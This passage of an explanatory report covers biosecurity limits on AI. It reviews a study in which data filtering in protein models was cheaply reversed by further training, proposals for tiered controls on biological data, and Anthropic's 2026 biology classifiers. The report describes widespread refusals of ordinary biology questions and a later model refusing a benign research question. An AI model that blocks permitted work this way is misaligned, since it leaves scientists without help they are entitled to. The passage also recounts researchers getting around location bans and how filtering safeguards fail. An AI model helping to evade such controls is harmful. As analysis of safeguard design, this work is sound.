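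Evo 2 also had no counterpart trained the same way on unfiltered data. An earlier study improved some of Evo 2's abilities by training it further on excluded genomes, but without that comparison the study could not show whether this had restored everything lost to the filter. EvolutionaryScale had reported that its filter reduced performance on viral proteins. Nobody had yet compared otherwise identical filtered and unfiltered biological models at several sizes to measure how the loss changes as a model grows and how much further training would fully reverse it.

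### Protein models trained with and without viruses

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues made the missing comparison. They trained 23 models from scratch, using the ESM-2 design in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one model on the full database of nearly 50 million proteins and the others on filtered versions. Every model trained for the same number of steps.

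| What the filter removed | Proteins removed | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses, and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The team trained the 3-billion-parameter model only on the full database and the two broadest filtered versions.

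Even with labels on every protein, the team had to make choices. The two narrowest filters work by family, so if one member infects humans, they remove the whole family. The database of virus hosts was also incomplete, with no human host listed for three viruses that cause human disease. The team added these by hand to a separate group of pathogens on government control lists. Nine other entries on those lists had no automatic match in the taxonomy.

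The last line of the table shows how much viruses share with other life. To remove the relatives of viral proteins, the team had to discard more than four non-viral proteins for every viral one.

The team tested the models in three ways. They hid amino acids and measured how well each model predicted them. They compared each model's predictions about mutations with 217 sets of laboratory measurements, 31 of them on viral proteins. They also checked how well each model's internal calculations revealed which parts of a folded protein touch each other.

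Filtering made all three worse for viruses, at least in the larger models. With all viruses removed from the training data, the rank correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects on viral proteins (where 1 is a perfect match) fell by 0.124 at 3 billion parameters and by 0.068 at 650 million. The smaller models showed no statistically clear change. Precision in predicting contacts within viral proteins fell by 2.8 percentage points in the largest model.

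Performance on non-viral proteins barely changed. The loss on hidden amino acids changed by at most 0.008, which alters the probability of a typical correct answer by less than 1 per cent, and contact prediction improved slightly in the largest models. Viral proteins were separated from other proteins much more cleanly than medicine was from biology in the text experiments, probably because viral proteins make up so little of the corpus and teach a model little about the rest.

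The effect of filtering out viruses grew with model size, as it did when researchers filtered medical text. From the smallest model to the largest, the unfiltered version's correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196, while the filtered version's rose by only 0.071, or 36 per cent as much. On non-viral mutations, the filtered version gained 99 per cent as much as the unfiltered one. Larger models apparently learn more from viral examples, and can't fully make up for their absence by learning more about cells.

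### Where the loss fell

The results differed greatly between virus families, which the averages don't show. Among families with enough test proteins to measure, one accounted for about 77 per cent of the largest model's loss on hidden viral amino acids. That family supplied only six of the 31 viral mutation datasets but accounted for just over half of the total drop in correlation. It was also the only family for which the team could be confident that mutation predictions had become worse. For two other families, with 14 datasets between them, the average change was tiny.

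The unfiltered models had performed best on that family, so their performance there could fall the most. Bigot and colleagues point out that many of the family's proteins have counterparts in cells, which may explain why models learn it so well. Those counterparts stayed in the corpus when the team removed only viruses, but evidently could not replace the viral examples.

More important for a harm category, most of the drop in performance on hidden amino acids was in viruses that infect humans but are not on the control lists. The filter changed the models most where they were already competent, which is not necessarily where the danger is greatest. An average score on "viral proteins" could therefore fall sharply while performance on a particular listed pathogen, already poor, barely changed.

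Broader filters had a somewhat larger effect. At 650 million parameters, removing only human-infecting families raised the average loss on viral proteins by 0.102. Removing all viruses and their relatives raised it by 0.161, about 1.6 times as much, but removed 42 times as many proteins. The narrower filters had little effect on virus families other than those they removed, which suggests that knowledge of one family doesn't carry over easily to another, at least in these models.

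Some knowledge did carry over from cells to viruses. Filtering the training data harmed predictions of viral fitness (how well a virus functions or reproduces) more than predictions of viral protein stability. A model can presumably learn much about stability from any protein, because the same physical forces act on all of them.

### How long the effect lasted

Training the filtered models further on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. Maiwald and colleagues estimated the computing cost at under 80 dollars even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, and they think it could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. Their estimate leaves out the work of finding and preparing the sequences, most of which are public.

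The researchers conclude that filtering is moderately effective but not a robust safeguard on its own. They trained each model only once and for fewer steps than the original ESM-2. The effect of filtering was still growing when training stopped, so the experiment may understate it. But filtering might have less effect on models that can look up related proteins while they work. No available benchmark converts a change in these scores into a change in the risk of harm. The team withheld its models and the removed data because the results could help someone misuse such a model.

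In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) introduce a set of tests called BioRiskEval and find that a filtered model can retain some of the excluded knowledge. In a later article, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson add that Evo 2's predictions are still too modest and unreliable for easy misuse.

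### Controlled organisms and controlled sequences

Governments had to draw similar boundaries long before anyone trained these models. The US Select Agent rules restrict access to named bacteria, viruses, fungi and toxins. That worked well when people got organisms mainly from laboratories that already had them. Once companies could manufacture DNA to order, they needed to know whether a sequence belonged to a listed organism, which is hard to determine from a list of names when the sequence is incomplete or slightly altered.

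The National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) examined whether regulators could define select agents by sequence. The committee found that they could classify a new sequence by its similarity to known ones, though they would have to decide how much of an organism's genome must be present and how closely each part must match. No one could yet predict from the sequence alone whether an organism would be dangerous, and the committee thought this might remain so for decades or even more than a century.

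Part of the difficulty is that "Select Agent" is a policy designation, which officials base on public perception, economic impact and the availability of treatments as well as biology. Two organisms with equally harmful genomes could be treated differently because a vaccine exists for one of them, and even a perfect biological model could not predict that difference from DNA. The committee noted that many species have both harmful and harmless members, and that the National Research Council could find no single criterion that identifies threats, since genes with potential for misuse come from all of biology. A filter that removes viruses, or everything on a list, will miss some of these genes.

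Its forecast about design has proved less accurate. In 2010, researchers had had only a few modest successes in designing single proteins. By June 2026, a new ESM model had produced laboratory-tested proteins that bind to five disease targets, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models* (2026). But the committee ranked single proteins as the easiest prediction problem and the interaction of a pathogen with its host as the hardest, so success with the first is little evidence of progress on the second.

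The committee's warning about prediction applies directly to current models. A tool that could reliably identify dangerous genomes for a regulator could also help someone design one. The committee therefore opposed a special research programme to predict the properties of Select Agents. It considered a list of names, with sequence rules to clarify what the list covers, a reasonable strategy for the foreseeable future.

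### Grading data by what a model could learn

More recent proposals try to define the controlled material by its effect on AI. After a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on biological data to prevent harmful uses of AI. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) presented the idea in *Science* in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that they would protect only a narrow band of biological data and leave the rest open.

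The companion paper by Bloomfield and colleagues, presented at a 2025 workshop, sets out five "biosecurity data levels" based on what a model could reasonably be expected to learn from the data.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes |
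| 2 | Certain properties of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which hosts they infect |
| 3 | Certain properties of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural ones |

Level 0 data would have no restrictions. At higher levels, researchers might have to work in a secure computing environment, where they would run their code on the data and take away only results that someone has checked. The rules would apply to newly created data, so sequences that are already public would stay public.

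This definition is closer to the company policies than "all viruses" is, because it starts from a capability. It also distinguishes a virus's sequence from measurements of what the virus does, which a taxonomic label can't do. But an official who receives a new dataset can't observe the capability it would confer. The proposal therefore lists example data types for each level. These depend on the kind of measurement and the virus family, so taxonomy remains part of the rule.

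The scheme assumes that data mainly improve abilities closely related to their content, and that measurements of function matter most. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if models can generalize well enough from sequences. Maiwald and colleagues' results give the first assumption some support, since each filter mainly affected the families it removed. But they removed only protein sequences, so they didn't test whether withholding the more sensitive measurements at levels 2 to 4 would have a larger effect.

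Scarcity is a better reason to concentrate on those measurements. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), which discusses a National Academies report, notes that well-curated biological data are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Someone who wants to undo a filter can download public sequences, but would have more trouble replacing laboratory measurements that never became public.

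The most obvious worry is that access controls could slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the levels would have worked early in that pandemic. The proposal recommends that policymakers lift restrictions for pathogens causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. But someone would first have to decide whether an outbreak qualified, and researchers may need to share data to determine that.

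Controls on shared data also do not cover private collections. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that proprietary or state-controlled datasets can give models abilities that outsiders cannot easily evaluate. A level assigned by one country's regulator would do little about such datasets.

Other proposals give the controls a wider purpose or put them elsewhere. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, proposes managed access to American biological data on people, crops, livestock and pathogens, partly because the data are now too scattered for researchers to use well. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would have developers assess each tool's risk and set access to match. Developers can test a finished tool, so they have less need to guess what its training data will make possible. But they cannot control who uses a tool once people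 can download it, whereas a data provider may still be able to withhold the measurements needed to extend it. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) treats the two approaches as complementary, and Maiwald and colleagues likewise suggest that filtering may need support from controls on models or data.

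## What happens when a harm category is enforced on users' questions?

Controls on a finished model apply to users' requests, so they can in principle take account of who is asking and what they want. Anthropic's handling of biology questions in 2026 is an unusually well-documented example. Within a few months, the company restricted almost the whole subject, narrowed the restriction to certain fields, and began giving approved scientists wider access.

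### A rule for almost all of biology

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, its classifiers screened for biology requests as well as the cyber requests described earlier. If a classifier detected a restricted task, a less capable Claude Opus model was supposed to answer instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The company explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users.

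Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious user, and the company judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. A precise classifier would take time to build. With a broad one, Anthropic could release the model for other uses immediately instead of holding it back for weeks or months.

Earlier Claude models had much narrower restrictions, which mostly aimed to stop novices from recreating known biological weapons. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic says it can no longer be sure that its newer models wouldn't help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. This change matches the two thresholds in the company's policy. The new rule probably covered the whole subject because nobody can list the topics behind weapons that don't exist yet, whereas a rule about known weapons can be limited to certain topics.

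A simple inequality shows why a developer might accept so many mistakes. Suppose a request has probability *p* of coming from someone who would use the answer to cause harm. Let *H* be the extra harm if that person gets Fable's answer instead of the weaker model's, and let *b* be the extra benefit to an honest user. Blocking is the better choice when:

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*b*

If *H* is a million times as large as *b*, blocking makes sense whenever *p* is above about one in a million, and many biology questions might meet that condition. But *H* and *b* both depend on the difference between the two models. If both models answer a school question equally well, blocking it prevents no harm, and the user loses nothing as long as the fallback works smoothly.

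Users reported that harmless requests triggered Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

### An outside test of the classifier

An outside tester tried to measure the problem in June and published the results informally as *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. The tester took the first 15 questions from each of eight MMLU subjects and gave each question to Fable 5 in a separate session of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The table's last column gives the 95 per cent confidence interval for each rate, calculated as if the 15 questions were a random sample.

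| MMLU subject | Questions blocked | Range consistent with the result |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 78–100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 45–92% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 32–84% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 27–79% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0–8% |

The classifier blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36 per cent, but that rate depends on the mix of subjects. It blocked 72 per cent of the 60 questions on biology, chemistry and medicine. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions in the same setup, so the blocks evidently came from Fable's safeguards.

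Many of the blocked biology and chemistry questions had almost nothing to do with weapons. One was about natural selection in giraffes, and another was about how long muscles take to recover after hard exercise. The blocks also produced error messages instead of answers from the weaker model. The tester points out that one such error can halt an automated job in which several copies of a model work together.

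The most surprising result is that the classifier blocked high-school biology more often than virology. With so few questions, though, this could be due to chance. If the classifier treated the two subjects alike, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten. The tester also used the first questions in each file rather than a random sample. The classifier was measured only once, and Anthropic can change it at any time without changing the model.

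The evidence for the general pattern is better. Anthropic confirmed that it had blocked almost all biology queries, so the high rates were not an artifact of the tester's setup. Silicon Canals reports that journalists at The Verge and Business Insider also found that the classifier reacted to questions about mRNA vaccines, basic cancer mechanisms and what mitochondria are. Li and colleagues had used the role of mitochondria as their example of general knowledge that a developer should keep.

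A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, reported blocks in new Claude Code sessions where the user had typed only "Hello". Claude Code also sends the model information about the user's project, which may have triggered the classifier.

The computer security result fits Anthropic's decision to treat security education as benign. The company was already sorting cybersecurity requests partly by action, but was still sorting biology requests almost entirely by subject.

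### The August revision

Anthropic trains the biology classifier from written rules, which it calls a constitution. Over several weeks in the summer, its staff rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then produced new training examples from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research.

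Anthropic reports that the update it announced on 7 August reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in testing across its products. For every 100 biology requests the first version blocked, the new version would therefore block roughly 15. If the new version misses little that the company wants to restrict, the other 85 blocks were unnecessary by the company's revised standard, and the first version's precision was at most about 15 per cent. It was probably lower, because the new version still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless as a safety margin.

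That calculation relies on the August description of the figure. A month later, in *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic described the 85 per cent as a fall in blocks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If this narrower description is right, there is no published figure for biology as a whole. Anthropic also hasn't said how many harmful requests the new classifier misses, so outsiders can't tell whether it became more precise without losing recall.

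After the update, Fable could more often help people interpret test results, understand symptoms and study biology, and it could do more for doctors and nurses. It still sent Opus 5 the requests that Anthropic considered dual-use, "including virology, toxicology, and molecular design". Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

Virology, toxicology and molecular design are academic fields. The level of the question also seems to matter, since someone asking about flu symptoms should now get an answer even though flu is caused by a virus. Anthropic's cutoff therefore ended up close to the middle hazard level in WMDP, which covers expert-level virology but not general biology. Li and colleagues chose that level for a public test, but in Fable a similar cutoff determined which scientists could use the model for their work.

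Two of Anthropic's own examples show the difficulty. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, researchers isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that restricts toxicology would presumably have sent the captopril team to the weaker model, although their purpose was harmless.

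### What working biologists report

The complaints continued after August and spread to other models. Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick write in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) that Constantinides found the safeguards on Claude Opus erratic. Opus refused test questions about the structure of DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses.

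In September the two asked several models a research question about a technique used to analyse patient samples for microbes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Opus 5, answered, as did four open-weight models. Quick, an expert in the field, graded Opus 5's answer at 75 per cent and the open models' answers at between 60 and 85 per cent.

The researchers present this as a single example, with one question and one judge. In this case, the restriction probably achieved nothing, because models that anyone can download gave answers of similar quality. *H* in the inequality above was therefore close to zero, while the researchers lost the use of a tool.

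According to the refusal notice, Opus 5.5 "is more capable and has stronger safeguards as a result". The same question, worded the same way, had been acceptable for the previous model. This change is consistent with policies that define harm by how much a model adds, but it means that a biologist's method can stop working after an upgrade.

### Five research projects

Anthropic's September report on misuse includes five cases of scientists using Claude for biology that could support weapons development. The scientists had all bypassed the company's ban on use from certain countries. Anthropic doesn't claim they intended harm, and it withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries.

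| Research | Possible benefit | Anthropic's concern | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant application for gain-of-function work on chikungunya virus | Vaccines and treatments | The virus could become more harmful, and a military institute would do the work | Blocked it |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Early warning of natural pandemic strains | Someone could create such a strain, or release one by accident | Limited it to the weakest models |
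| Grant application on how orthopoxviruses, a group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | A better understanding of how to weaken these viruses | The same findings could help preserve or enhance the ability | Let it through |
| A catalogue of venom molecules, with software to optimize them | Painkillers and antidepressants | Some of the molecules could incapacitate people | Mostly let it through |
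| Redesigning toxins on a computer | Largely medical | A national programme paid for it, and the researcher wanted progress reports kept vague | Mostly let it through |

Anthropic found most of the last three projects through evidence that did not come from its safeguards, and at least the two toxin researchers lost their accounts for breaking the rules on location. Some coverage wrongly gave the impression that the safeguards had stopped all five.

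The classifiers worked as Anthropic had designed them. None of the five cases involved Fable, and the classifiers on the other models were mainly meant to keep novices from making known weapons. These users were experts working on new compounds or on the basic biology of viruses. Fable's August restrictions would probably have covered all five projects, since they fall within virology, toxicology and molecular design. They would also cover every honest laboratory doing similar work.

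The venom project shows that a request may contain little of the information needed to judge it. In August, Anthropic cited a drug derived from snake venom as an example of why toxicology can be valuable. In September, it listed a search for painkillers in venom among its worrying cases. The second case differed mostly in its circumstances: the state supported the research, the user had concealed their location, and international assessments had raised concerns about toxin research in that country. A classifier that read only the scientific questions would have had none of this information.

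Anthropic also concludes that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use areas, and that a classifier therefore "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". It warns that experienced actors exploit this ambiguity, and that an openly stated wish to do harm often suggests an unsophisticated user. Screening for stated intent would therefore tend to catch the people least able to carry out an attack.

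Outside experts disagreed about how worrying the five cases were. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who reviewed the findings before publication, thought they gave real-world support to fears that bad actors were trying to use advanced AI covertly, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more cautious. He told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that the pathogens already make people ill in parts of the world, and that research on them "is not suspicious on its own". The US military also sponsors infectious disease research to protect its troops, so a military institute's involvement proves little. Scientists in blocked countries may have tried to avoid Anthropic's controls simply because they wanted the best tools.

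Koblentz has the stronger argument about the five cases, because Anthropic published no evidence of what the research was for. But his point also makes Anthropic's problem harder. If neither the science nor the employer shows what the research is for, the company has to decide about access without knowing. In 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but the company didn't say how many were not.

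### Checking the person instead of the question

Anthropic responds by giving verified users more access. Its Life Sciences Verification Program lets approved professionals use Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1, with safeguards that allow professional research and development. The other safeguards stay in place. The company has since extended the program to Opus and Sonnet models. It runs a parallel program for security professionals, which has had three levels of access since October (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

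In the fields the program covers, Anthropic has to classify people by their identity and work, whereas the Fable classifier sorts requests by topic. Two people could therefore send the same toxicology question and get answers from different models. This is one of the few places where a developer can apply the part of a harm definition that concerns who receives the help. A verified team looking for a drug like captopril could use the best model, which no rule about toxicology as a subject would allow.

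The first drawback was delay. Fable came out in June, but the program had only just enrolled its first participants when Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic said it planned to open the program to the wider life-science community. In the meantime, most professional biologists had to use a weaker model for the restricted fields.

At that point, access to Mythos 5.1 was also limited to US organizations. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and said it was working to include international partners. Chikungunya mostly affects tropical and subtropical countries, so many of the scientists with the strongest reasons to study it were probably outside the program.

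Users also give up some privacy. Anthropic thinks that to provide safe access, it needs information about accounts and institutions and must retain some data to detect misuse. A university laboratory might accept this more easily than a drug company with unpublished compounds. For business customers, Anthropic has developed a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud, and by default the customer does any human review.

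Verification can also go wrong. To judge whether research belonged to a weapons programme, Koblentz would want to see the scientist's publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding, and evidence that the country has an active programme. An AI company can check some of this from public records, but intelligence agencies normally handle the question of whether a country has an active programme, which may be one reason for involving the government. In the five cases, the rules on location would have excluded every user without establishing what any of the research was for.

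No US policy requires companies to do any of this, so each company currently decides for itself which biologists to trust. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for finding and publishing the cases but noted that its efforts were voluntary. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports growing calls for the government to review new models and set safety standards.

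Even an honest scientist may not know a project's purpose. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive work because nobody had told them the overall goal. Such a scientist could answer every question on an application for verified access truthfully and still be contributing to a weapon. Anthropic expects to keep filters on the highest-risk material even where it offers verified access to the rest.
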